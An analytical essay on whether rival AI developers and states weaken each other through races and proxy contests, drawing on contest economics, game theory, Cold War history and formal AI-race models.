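# Do rival AI developers weaken each other? Two-party races, proxy contests and the Cold War comparison

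## What mutual weakening means and how to test for it

Mutual weakening is a contest that leaves both rivals worse off than they would have been without it. The claim about AI is that two developers of advanced systems see each other as threats but avoid an open attack, because retaliation, lawsuits or lost customers would do the attacker too much harm. Instead, each tries to out-build the other and puts pressure on it through third parties such as allies, customers, politicians and countries that host data centres. According to the claim, both spend heavily and suffer damage, and neither gains a lead large enough to justify this. The comparison is with the Cold War, in which the United States and the Soviet Union built up weapons and backed opposite sides in other countries' wars without openly fighting each other.

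In an arms race, two rivals each build up capability in response to the other's build-up. In a proxy contest, they compete through third parties. Either can occur without the other, and neither necessarily leaves both rivals worse off, so evidence of a race or a proxy contest is not by itself evidence of mutual weakening.

Among states, the rivals are the United States and China. Journalists who spoke privately with President Biden's senior officials reported that they judged every move on AI by whether it kept China from getting there first. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes that account and also a sceptical one, which holds that the US-China race began largely as a Western fiction and that the actual race is between American companies. If the sceptics are right, the United States could still be harming China, and taking losses of its own to do so, but only one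 of the two countries would be racing.

At the level of firms, the rivals are OpenAI, which released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded and which makes the Claude models. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13 billion, nearly triple Anthropic's, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*. Anthropic then overtook OpenAI, with sales of $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, nearly $11 billion more than OpenAI's, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*. Part of that gap exists because Anthropic counts everything it sells through cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI deducts the partners' share. Anthropic went public in November 2026. Asianet Newsable valued it at $1.8 trillion after its debut, while Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, put it at about $1.2 trillion late that month,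 roughly level with OpenAI.

Rivalries between companies and between states overlap. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes role-playing exercises in which races were sometimes strictly between companies and sometimes directly between states. In most games, however, states used companies as proxies in the race.

### Three activities that share the name "race"

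A developer can improve itself, by training a better model or hiring better researchers. It can raise its rival's costs, for instance by persuading a supplier to turn the rival away. Or it can attack the rival's people, systems or facilities, which is direct confrontation. People call all three racing, but only the second and third are meant to hurt the rival.

Economists who study contests draw a similar line. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, use "effort" for resources that a contestant spends on its own chance of winning and "sabotage" for resources that it spends on lowering a rival's. They write a contestant's expected payoff as

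π = w₂ + p·Δw − c

where w₂ is the loser's prize, Δw is the extra that the winner gets, p is the contestant's probability of winning (which depends on everyone's effort and sabotage) and c is the cost of its own effort and sabotage. The probabilities add up to one. With only two contestants, then, every point that sabotage takes off the rival's chance lands on the saboteur's. A third contestant would pick up some of that gain for free.

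Chowdhury and Gürtler use the term "sabotage" broadly. It includes the Watergate break-in and the tactics of John H. Patterson of the National Cash Register Company, who in the 1890s sent men to follow rival salesmen from shop to shop and talk customers into cancelling their orders. The working-paper version (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2012) lists three methods: making a rival's efforts less effective, making them more expensive, and denying the rival resources. For AI, it helps to distinguish raising a rival's costs from attacking it, because a regulation or an exclusive contract can be lawful and quiet, whereas a break-in or a bombed data centre invites retaliation in kind.

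A firm can improve itself and raise a rival's costs with the same spending, as when its larger research budget forces the rival to match it.

### Raising rivals' costs

Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, trace the idea of making a competitor's operations more expensive to a 1968 example about wages, and credit the first formal model to Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*. Salop and Scheffman compared the tactic with predatory pricing, where a firm sells at a loss, hoping to drive a competitor out and recover the money later. Raising a competitor's costs has several advantages over predatory pricing. It is profitable immediately, even if the competitor stays in business, because a firm with higher costs cuts its output, which lets prices rise. The firm that does it also doesn't need more money than its victim. For example, a mandatory product standard may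 shut rivals out at almost no cost to the firm that lobbied for it.

The firm may gain even when its own costs go up. Salop and Scheffman cite an industry-wide wage contract that raised costs for everybody, but more for small firms that relied on labour than for large ones that relied on machines. For the firm to profit, they say, the price it can charge for its original output must rise by more than its average cost.

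In a hypothetical example, Firm A lobbies for a licensing rule that costs it $1 per unit and costs its smaller rival, Firm B, $3 per unit. The outcome depends on how easily customers can buy something else.

| | Before the rule | After, customers have few substitutes | After, customers have many substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | $10.00 | $12.00 | $10.50 |
| A: units sold | 100 | 100 | 100 |
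| A: average cost | $6.00 | $7.00 | $7.00 |
| **A: profit** | **$400** | **$500** | **$350** |
| B: units sold | 50 | 40 | 25 |
| B: average cost | $7.50 | $10.00 | $9.25 |
| **B: profit** | **$125** | **$80** | **about $31** |

(B's average cost rises by less than $3 because B stops making its most expensive units.)

When customers have few substitutes, A pays an extra dollar per unit under the rule, charges two dollars more and ends up $100 ahead. B and the customers lose, which is ordinary one-sided harm. With many substitutes, the same rule leaves both firms poorer, and only that outcome should be called mutual weakening. A firm that misjudges how readily its customers will switch can therefore cause mutual weakening while trying to profit.

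Salop and Scheffman's model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones that take the market price as given, which does not describe OpenAI and Anthropic well. The profit condition still applies to them, because it is arithmetic about a firm's own margin. It applies less well to governments. The US government does not sell AI at a market price, and if it gains from China's higher costs, that is mostly because it cares about its position relative to China.

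### Relative and absolute gains

An actor's absolute gain is what it gets, and its relative gain is what it gets compared with its rival. If one economy grows by 5% and the other by 8%, both gain in absolute terms, but the slower one loses relative to the other.

Scholars of international relations have long argued over whether absolute or relative gains drive states. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, describes a division between neoliberal institutionalists, who assume that states look mainly to absolute gains and who are hopeful about cooperation, and structural realists, who assume that states look largely to relative gains and who expect conflict.

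In two simple games, each side chooses whether to hold back or build. The numbers rank each side's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking first.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint restraint:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

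A prefers building whether B holds back (4 over 3) or builds (2 over 1). B reasons the same way, so both build and get 2 each, when they could have gotten 3 each by holding back.

In the stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to hold back:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if they stay at their posts and trap a stag. If one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) applied the story to arms. Neither player in a stag hunt wants to exploit the other, but they can still end up at 2, 2 because each has to worry that the other will misunderstand the situation or lose its nerve. How much each worries depends on what it would lose by being the only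 one to hold back. Jervis argues that a state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does.

Jervis also gives an early example of this kind of ranking. In a British army memo of 1903, W. G. Nicholson considered railways that Britain and Russia might build to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If both built, he wrote, Britain would "have spent a good deal of money and be no better off". He still favoured building, because a Russian line without a British one would be much worse. Jervis points out that Nicholson never considered that neither side might build.

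Concern for relative gains can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the rankings are quantities and each side subtracts some fraction k of its rival's payoff from its own. In the stag hunt, joint restraint is then worth 4 − 4k, and building against a restrained rival is worth 3 − k. Once k exceeds one third, building is the better choice whatever the other side does, and for any k between one third and one the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The threshold is higher when joint restraint is worth more. If it were worth 10 instead of 4, k would have to exceed seven ninths.

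Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) concludes that relative gains impede cooperation between two actors, but that they matter much less if the underlying situation was not already a prisoner's dilemma, and less still with more than two competitors. How much they impede cooperation between AI developers therefore depends a good deal on whether AI is a two-party contest.

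When each side cares only about the gap between them (k = 1), joint restraint and joint building both score zero. The concept of mutual weakening cannot apply here, because equal losses leave the gap unchanged. "Worse off" must therefore be defined in absolute terms. Relative gains help explain why a rival might accept an absolute loss, but they do not cancel it.

Some races fit neither table. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a 2026 paper, uses a game played over several rounds. In each round, a player earns 2.4 for developing unsafely against a safe opponent, 2 if both are unsafe, 1 if both are safe and 0.6 for being the only safe one. Game theorists call this ordering a Deadlock. Both players do better when both race than when both hold back, so within a round racing weakens neither of them. The dilemma appears only when the risk of disaster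 builds up over the whole game. Two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster. Racing therefore becomes the worse joint outcome once the risk of disaster passes 9/68, or about 13%. Two people who agree about everything except that risk could disagree about whether the rivals are harming themselves.

### Four tests

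Four questions turn the claim into something that a particular case can fail.

1. *Was the act aimed at the rival?* A better model hurts competitors, but so does any good product. The evidence needed is a stated purpose, or a design that makes little sense except as a way to hurt the other side.
2. *Did the rival end up worse off than it would otherwise have been?* A slower rise counts as harm, and a fall that was coming anyway does not.
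3. *Did the actor pay too?* Spending money is not enough. Firm A in the example spent an extra dollar per unit and came out ahead. For mutual weakening, the actor's costs have to exceed what it gained.
4. *Was the harm done through a third party in place of a direct attack?* This asks for a go-between, and also for some sign that the rival held back from attacking openly because of the cost.

The questions about harm and payment test for mutual weakening, and those about aim and third parties test whether it happened in the way the Cold War comparison suggests. For example, in 1914 the American aluminium producer Alcoa allegedly contracted with power utilities to withhold electricity from competing producers, a case that *Exclusion and Antitrust* calls a classic. If the allegation is true, the contracts were aimed at rivals, worked through third parties and raised the rivals' costs. But Alcoa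 could then charge more for its own aluminium, so it probably gained overall, which would make this a proxy contest without mutual weakening.

The question about harm is the hardest of the four because it requires a comparison with something that never happened. According to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI's sales rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second and $10 billion in the third. Anthropic sold $17 billion in that third quarter. Anthropic may have weakened OpenAI despite this growth, since OpenAI might have grown faster alone. But Anthropic's lead doesn't prove that it did, since some of its customers might never have bought AI from anyone if two firms hadn't been competing to supply it. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might not have arrived so quickly without the intense rivalry between the two, in which case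 each firm may owe part of its revenue to the other.

Theory alone does not settle whether rivals weaken each other. Salop and Scheffman found that when a dominant firm raises its rivals' costs, the rivals' profits may rise or fall, because the market price rises too. Chowdhury and Gürtler note that people rarely record sabotage, so there are almost no studies of it in real settings outside sport, and most of the evidence comes from laboratories.

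The remaining comparisons vary in quality. The best is with a similar actor that the act did not affect, or between the rival's results before and after the act, if they changed sharply at that moment and nothing else did. The rival's earlier plans and forecasts are a weaker guide, since forecasts are often wrong. Its own statements about its injuries are weaker still, because a company has reason to exaggerate them when it wants a subsidy or a court order, and a government that wants to look strong has reason to deny them.

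## The Cold War precedent: who was weakened, and by what

The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 after more than four decades of rivalry with the United States, which was left as the only superpower. Both countries had spent heavily on weapons and foreign wars, but the outcome looks more like one side's defeat than mutual weakening. Scholars still disagree about how much of the Soviet collapse the rivalry caused.

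### Why the superpowers avoided open war

By the late 1960s each superpower had a secure second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that could survive a surprise attack and still devastate the attacker. Submarines carried some and hardened silos protected others. Neither side could win by striking first, so neither had much reason to start a nuclear war or to fear that the other would.

According to the stability-instability paradox, rivals who feel safe from nuclear war feel freer to fight conventional wars, which then become more frequent. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) credits the British strategist Basil Liddell Hart with an early statement of the idea and notes that Glenn Snyder discussed the logic in 1965 without using the name. Following this logic, American strategists worried during the Cold War that the Soviet Union would feel confident enough to invade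 Western Europe. Many of them wanted to reduce nuclear stability on purpose, though they preferred to call this "coupling" a conventional war to a nuclear one.

Michael Krepon's *The Stability-Instability Paradox* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010), a short history of the idea, gives Jervis's general version from 1984, which holds that the more stable the balance is at the level of all-out nuclear war, the less stable it becomes at lower levels of violence. Krepon also went back to Snyder's widely cited essay and found that, right after stating the paradox, Snyder added that "one could argue precisely the opposite".

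One argument for the opposite view is that conventional wars can turn nuclear. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* models two nuclear states disputing something that neither wants enough to launch a nuclear strike for. They may still fight a conventional war, and the forces they choose for it affect both who is likely to win and how likely the war is to escalate to nuclear use. If the risk of escalation is large, fear of it should discourage small wars too.

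The timing of Cold War crises also fits the paradox poorly. Krepon observes that the worst ones, over Korea, Berlin and Cuba, came early in the nuclear competition. The Korean War began in 1950, less than a year after the first Soviet atomic test, when Moscow had no secure way of retaliating against American cities. Secure retaliation on both sides therefore can't explain that war. It better explains why the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan stayed limited. Scholars still disagree about newer cases. Park's *Nuclear Opportunism* applies the paradox to the conflicts of 2025, while Bailo and Goldsmith (2022) call it potentially misleading for the war in Ukraine.

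The superpowers did sometimes fight each other directly, but both governments worked to keep the clashes small. From November 1950, Soviet pilots flew MiG-15 fighters against American aircraft over Korea. Their planes had Chinese or North Korean markings, and the pilots had orders to stay away from enemy-held territory, where they might be captured. American officials knew about this and kept quiet, since publicity would have brought pressure for a wider war. In October 1962, a Soviet missile crew shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba, killing its pilot, and President Kennedy chose not to retaliate.

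### The weight of the arms race

The superpowers kept building weapons even when each could retaliate after a nuclear first strike. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, Cold War leaders never accepted that deterrence came from mutual vulnerability, and they spent years looking for an advantage. In a popular account, the Soviet Union then exhausted itself trying to keep up.

Testing this requires knowing what the Soviet Union spent, and the Soviet government lied about that. According to Harrison (2003), *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?*, the published defence budget stayed between 17 and 18 billion rubles a year through the 1970s and early 1980s. It covered mainly the running costs of the armed forces, while officials entered weapons purchases and military research under spending on the civilian economy.

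Outsiders tried several ways round this. The CIA counted Soviet weapons and troops and put a price on each. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and independent scholars such as William Lee and Dmitri Steinberg relied more on decoding Soviet statistics. Harrison compares their results for 1980:

| Estimate for 1980 | Billion rubles | Share of Soviet GNP |
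|---|---|---|
| DIA | 96–107 | 15.5–17.3% |
| Lee | 93–106 | 15.0–17.1% |
| CIA | 94 | 15.2% |
| Steinberg | 81 | 13.1% |
| Soviet budget, as Moscow restated it in 1989 | 49 | 7.9% |
| SIPRI | 49 | 7.9% |
| Soviet budget at the time | 17 | 2.8% |

Estimates of Soviet defence spending still differed widely in 1989. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy* reports that in March the Soviet defence minister was still claiming 3% of GNP. In May, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, admitted to 9%, and the Committee on the Present Danger, an American group that campaigned for higher defence spending, put the figure at 23 to 25%. Harrison also examined a secret Soviet report, apparently from 1981, that implies a figure of about 27% for 1980. Hescored its authenticity at 21 out of 40, about what would be expected by chance.

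In the mid-1980s, the CIA estimated that military spending took 7% of GNP in the United States and about 14% in the Soviet Union. It also estimated that the Soviet military programmes of 1983 would have cost $235 billion at American prices, when the United States was spending $204 billion. The two countries therefore supported military efforts of similar size, but the Soviet Union did so with a much smaller economy. This contrast depends on the higher estimates of the Soviet share. If the true share was about 8%, the Soviet burden was only slightly heavier than the American one.

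Harrison sets out a simple model of how a burden like this could bring down an economy. The Soviet Union needs a minimum level of investment to replace worn-out equipment, of consumption to keep people loyal and working, and of military force to deter the United States. American spending sets the military minimum. Suppose Soviet output is 100, the civilian minimums add up to 82 and the military minimum is 13, which leaves a surplus of 5. If output and civilian needs grow by 2% a year and the military requirement grows by 4%, the surplus runs out after about 17 years. From then on the country has to let its factories decay, lose its people's loyalty or go without an adequate deterrent.

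Harrison doubts that this is what happened. Minimums of this kind are rarely sharp. Between 1941 and 1944, for example, Germany tripled its war production despite heavy bombing, while its civilians consumed less. The sequence is also wrong, because Gorbachev lowered the military minimum in the late 1980s to leave more room for investment and consumption, and the economy still began to collapse in 1990. Harrison concludes of the military burden: "We suppose it must have mattered but we are still not sure how."

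The CIA's figures don't show the rising burden that the model requires either. James Noren's history of the agency's research, *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, puts Soviet defence spending at 24% of GNP in 1951 and between 14 and 16% from 1960 to 1990. Harrison suggests that a steady share could still have done increasing damage if Soviet industry was bad at replacing scarce labour with machines. But Soviet weapons purchases were flat from 1975 to 1984, even though the American build-up had begun in the late 1970s. If an arms race means building in response to the other side, the Soviet Union was barely racing in those years, at least in what it bought. Its spending jumped between 1985 and 1987, but Noren leaves open whether the American build-up was the reason.

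### Missile defence and the Soviet retreat

The best-known version of the exhaustion argument concerns the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or Star Wars. President Reagan announced it in March 1983 as a research programme into shooting down Soviet missiles in flight, including from space. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, describes the two main views of its effect. On one view, SDI convinced Soviet leaders that their system could not sustain another technological race, so they made concessions and eventually accepted defeat. On the other, the Soviet Union changed for internal reasons, and American policy influenced the change but did not cause it.

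Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, always felt that the programme played some role in the Soviet Union's collapse, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. He is hardly neutral, and according to Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative*, most other writing on the subject has relied on American sources. Podvig instead used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on the defence industry from 1974 to 1990.

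According to the papers, the Soviet leadership approved two very large research programmes in July 1985, one on ground-based missile defence and one on space weapons, but Podvig thinks it unlikely that they put any measurable stress on the economy. The leadership made no commitment to deploy anything, and most of the projects never got past paper research. The most expensive projects were old. Work on a space-based laser called Skif had begun in 1976, for example, and the government had approved a new missile defence for Moscow in 1978. Podvig suspects that the defence industry bundled existing projects with the response to SDI to make their funding safer.

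By 1987, Soviet planners had settled on cheaper methods. They could fit missiles with faster-burning engines, giving the defence less time to hit them on the way up. They could also rotate the missiles so that a laser would not heat one spot, add decoys, or attack the American satellites. Most of this relied on proven technology, and much of it remained a contingency plan. Older American studies, which Noren cites, had already found that for every extra dollar the Soviet Union spent on attack, the United States would have to spend three to protect 70% of its industry.

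Podvig goes further and argues that SDI delayed disarmament. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Soviet Union offered large cuts in offensive weapons, then withdrew the offer because the United States refused to limit missile defence. The following year, confident that its countermeasures would work, the Soviet Union dropped the issue and signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles.

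The defence-industry adviser's files are good evidence against the exhaustion argument, which is about cost. They are a poor guide to what Gorbachev feared, and a defender of SDI could fairly reply that fear can change a government's policy without costing it anything. Nor do the files show that the arms race as a whole was affordable, since Podvig agrees that military spending was a heavy burden and that Soviet leaders were extremely concerned about it.

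Accounts that stress internal decline start much earlier. According to Noren, productivity growth in Soviet industry fell from nearly 5% a year in the late 1950s to about 2% in 1961–63, two decades before Reagan's build-up. CIA analysts at the time suggested several causes, including the military's claim on scarce scientists and engineers. When industry slumped again after 1975, they blamed shortages of raw materials, slow growth in energy supplies, congested railways and the priority planners gave the military.

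Bad luck and bad policy then hurt the Soviet economy in the 1980s. Energy prices fell after 1985, the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and poor weather destroyed about 30 billion rubles' worth of farm output between 1984 and 1987. Gorbachev's anti-alcohol campaign cut state revenue sharply. His partial reforms weakened central planning before markets had developed to replace it, and then the republics stopped supporting the union's budget. Noren allows that the system might have failed eventually anyway, but thinks these events made it fail sooner.

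Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth took a middle position in a 2000–01 article in *International Security*. They argued that material pressure pushed Moscow to retreat, but that it came from several sources. The Soviet economy was falling behind, its empire and army were expensive, and the Cold War shut it out of the international production networks that were making Western companies more efficient. If they are right, the rivalry hurt the Soviet Union partly by isolating it, and weapons spending doesn't measure that damage.

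The arms race probably weakened both sides in one limited sense. It used resources that could have gone into consumption or investment, so both populations were likely poorer than if their governments had found a reliable way to build fewer weapons. The evidence is weak for the much stronger claim that American spending bankrupted the Soviet Union.

### Afghanistan, 1979–1989

Afghan communists seized power in April 1978, and within a year they faced revolts across much of the country. President Carter approved a small amount of non-military aid to the rebels in July 1979. Soviet troops invaded that December. They killed the communist leader, Hafizullah Amin, whom Moscow distrusted, and installed a replacement. The United States then began to arm the rebels, known as the mujahideen, through Pakistan's intelligence service, which chose the groups that got the weapons.

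American spending on the mujahideen grew from tens of millions of dollars a year to more than $600 million in 1987, and totalled roughly $3 billion over the decade. Saudi Arabia contributed about the same amount. No American units fought. The Soviet Union lost about 15,000 soldiers before it withdrew from Afghanistan in February 1989, and tens of thousands more were wounded. American intelligence analysts estimated that the war had cost Moscow about 15 billion rubles by the end of 1986. That is a little over 2 billion a year, compared with the CIA's figure of 94 billion for all Soviet defence spending in 1980. The war damaged the army's reputation and the public's trust in the government, but its cost was too small to have ruined the economy.

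Afghans lost far more than either superpower. Estimates of the dead range from about half a million to two million, in a country of roughly 15 million people. More than five million fled, mostly to Pakistan and Iran. The government the Soviet Union left behind survived until April 1992, a few months after Soviet aid ended. Mujahideen factions then fought each other for Kabul, and the Taliban captured it in 1996. The Taliban sheltered al-Qaeda, which attacked the United States on September 11, 2001. The United States invaded Afghanistan the next month and stayed for almost twenty years.

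By 1989, the Soviet Union had lost badly in the Afghan proxy war and the United States had lost very little, so the war was not a case of mutual weakening. American losses after 2001 don't change that verdict, because many decisions by other people came in between, including Pakistan's choice of whom to arm and the Taliban's choice of whom to shelter. By then there was also no Soviet Union left to compare with.

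In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), the political scientist John Mearsheimer describes two ways a state can weaken its rivals through a war without fighting in it. In "bait and bleed", the state provokes two rivals into a long war with each other. In "bloodletting", the war starts without the state's help, and the state only tries to make it longer and more damaging. Mearsheimer counts American support for the mujahideen as bloodletting. In an interview, he said he had believed at the time that the Soviets had "jumped into a giant quagmire" (Mearsheimer 2021). Most American national security experts had seen the invasion of Afghanistan as a sign that the Soviet Union was advancing.

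Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, claimed in 1998 that the United States had knowingly made a Soviet invasion more likely with its aid of July 1979. That would bring the aid closer to baiting. Soviet records suggest that the leadership worried mostly about the communist government's survival and Amin's loyalty, so the aid probably made little difference to the decision to invade.

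Mearsheimer compares the Soviet quagmire in Afghanistan to the American one in Vietnam, where the Soviet Union and China armed the North and about 58,000 Americans died. Each superpower lost a long war against a much weaker opponent that the other had supplied. If proxy contests weakened both superpowers, they did so one at a time, and the supplier in each war suffered little.

### What made indirect conflict attractive

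Four conditions made proxy contests a sensible choice for the superpowers, and AI developers may not share all of them.

1. *There were two dominant powers.* A loss for one was usually a gain for the other, so it made sense to help almost anybody who was fighting the rival. China complicated this. It fell out with Moscow in the 1960s and later supplied weapons to the mujahideen, and it gained from Soviet losses without having to pay most of the bill.

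2. *Their economies were largely separate.* Each could harm the other without losing important customers or suppliers. The separation was never complete: after a terrible harvest in 1963, Noren notes, the Soviet Union ordered the purchase of 11 million tons of wheat and flour, and in the 1970s it bought large amounts of Western grain and machinery. When Carter restricted grain sales in 1980 to punish the invasion of Afghanistan, American farmers objected, and Reagan lifted the restrictions the following year.

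3. *Retaliation was credible.* Each side believed that the other would answer an open attack, and that the answer could be catastrophic. Proposals to deter AI projects by threatening to sabotage them borrow this logic.

4. *Clients were willing to fight.* The Afghan rebels were already at war before American weapons arrived, and North Vietnam had its own reasons for wanting to unite the country. Clients like these took most of the casualties, but their patrons could not count on controlling them or even on keeping them in power. According to Noren, the Soviet Union had established positions of influence in Egypt, India, Afghanistan, Indonesia and Cuba by 1961, and then watched several of the strongmen it supported fall.

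## What two-player models of the race predict

The Cold War is a single case, and AI developers may not share the conditions that shaped it. Models of a two-player race offer another kind of evidence. The modeller sets out what each rival would gain or lose by racing, then works out what self-interested players would do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) credits *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) with the first formal treatment of an AI race to the bottom. In the 2016 model, competing teams skimp on safety to get ahead, which makes disaster more likely. Knowing too much about each other's progress makes the problem worse.

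Newer models give different results on whether racing leaves both rivals worse off. Much of the difference comes from what each modeller assumes causes the harm.

### A prize for coming first

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, model two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one without knowing the other's choice. Accelerating takes resources away from reducing risk.

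Exactly one country gets AGI first and receives a payoff A. The other adopts it later and receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents shared catastrophes such as people using AGI to make weapons of mass destruction, humans losing control of it, or a war between great powers.

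The model works for any values. Suppose that A is 100, B is 20, x is 25% and c is 10. The expected payoffs are then as follows, with Country 1's first:

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

If Country 2 stays at baseline, Country 1 gets 60 by staying at baseline too and 70 by accelerating. If Country 2 accelerates, Country 1 gets 30 at baseline and 50 by accelerating. Country 1 therefore accelerates in either case, and so does Country 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country gets 50 when both would have gotten 60 by staying at baseline.

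Now raise the shared cost to 30:

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

The best reply to acceleration is still to accelerate (a payoff of 30 rather than 10), but the best reply to baseline is now baseline (60 rather than 50). Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and its payoffs have the same order as those of a stag hunt. The two cases differ in whether c is smaller or larger than (0.5 − x)(A − B), the expected gain from accelerating while the other country doesn't. That gain is 20 with these numbers.

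If both countries accelerate, each is worse off by exactly c than if both had stayed at baseline. Their chances of winning return to 50% each, so the extra speed gains them nothing, and both bear the added risk. This fits the definition of mutual weakening, but only in expectation. When c is 10, the country that wins the accelerated race gets 90, which is more than the 60 it could expect under joint restraint, so it may not see itself as weakened.

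In a prisoner's dilemma, the loss also can't exceed (0.5 − x)(A − B), because with a larger c the game becomes a stag hunt. The most damaging races in this model are therefore ones that both countries could avoid if they trusted each other.

The model fits the Cold War awkwardly in two ways. First, accelerating itself costs nothing. The countries don't have to buy chips or divert money from consumption, so neither can exhaust itself trying to keep up, as the Soviet Union did in the popular account. Second, a country loses nothing more by matching its rival's acceleration, since both lose the full c as soon as one of them accelerates. Suppose instead that c is 10 when one country accelerates and 35 when both do. Then a country whose rival accelerates does better to stay at baseline, where it gets 30 instead of 25, so only one country would race. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a loss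 of this kind would change the game, but they don't work out how.

### Repeating the choice

Countries revise their plans over time, so Abraham and colleagues also let them choose again in every round until AGI arrives. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and both countries then collect interim returns from ordinary AI progress. Each gets C if both stayed at baseline and D if both accelerated. A country that accelerated alone gets F.

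The countries can now punish each other. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, each stays at baseline until the other accelerates once, and then accelerates for good. Restraint lasts if

c + p(C − D)/(1 − p) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)

The left side is what a country loses by setting off the punishment, and the right side is what it gains by moving first. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma above, where c is 10, C is 3, D is 2 and F is 5. If p is 0.9, the loss is 19 and the gain is 4.7, so both countries hold back. If p is 0.1, the loss is about 10 and the gain about 18, so neither country holds back. The countries stop holding back when p falls below about 0.52.

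Repetition can therefore make restraint possible even in a prisoner's dilemma, but it works best when AGI seems far off. Abraham and colleagues keep p fixed but note that in practice it may change as knowledge accumulates. If p falls as the technology advances, restraint will be hardest to maintain late in the race. Each country must also be able to detect that the other has accelerated before it can punish it, and Abraham and colleagues think this would require ways of verifying what each is doing.

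In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND, Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repetition. Root starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Repeated play makes the competition worse, as do the possibility of pre-emptive strikes and the possible "wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough. Conditions for cooperation could appear once Root includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

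These results don't necessarily contradict each other, because repeated games often have several equilibria. Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. In Abraham and colleagues' version, two countries that expect each other to accelerate for ever will do so.

Root's model is closest to the claim that rivals wear each other down, because the two countries deliberately harm each other and both grow more slowly as a result. In Abraham and colleagues' model, both countries instead suffer from a danger that neither wants. Countries can also threaten sabotage to prevent racing, as in the proposal known as mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

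### Racing ahead of safety

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

Each firm continuously chooses a development speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard (the rate at which disasters arrive) can increase as the leading firm gets further above the threshold.

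Before any disaster, firm i earns profit at the rate

exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ)

where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ is its rival's. The parameter α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β how much its rival's progress lowers it. Firms discount future profits at a rate r, and development has no direct cost.

Suppose that the firms start level, exactly on the safety threshold, and that the hazard above it is a constant λ. If they pace, both advance at speed g and stay on the threshold. If they race, both advance at speed 1. Measured in multiples of its current profit, each firm's expected payoff is

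- 1/(r − g(α − β)) if both pace
- 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) if both race

Racing makes profits grow faster, but the hazard works like a higher discount rate because the firm may not survive to earn them. With α = 0.5, β = 0.3, g = 0.5 and r = 0.4, the payoffs are:

| Hazard λ | Both pace | Both race | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.33 | 4.00 | only racing |
| 0.10 | 3.33 | 3.33 | racing and pacing |
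| 0.20 | 3.33 | 2.50 | racing and pacing |
| 0.30 | 3.33 | 2.00 | only pacing |

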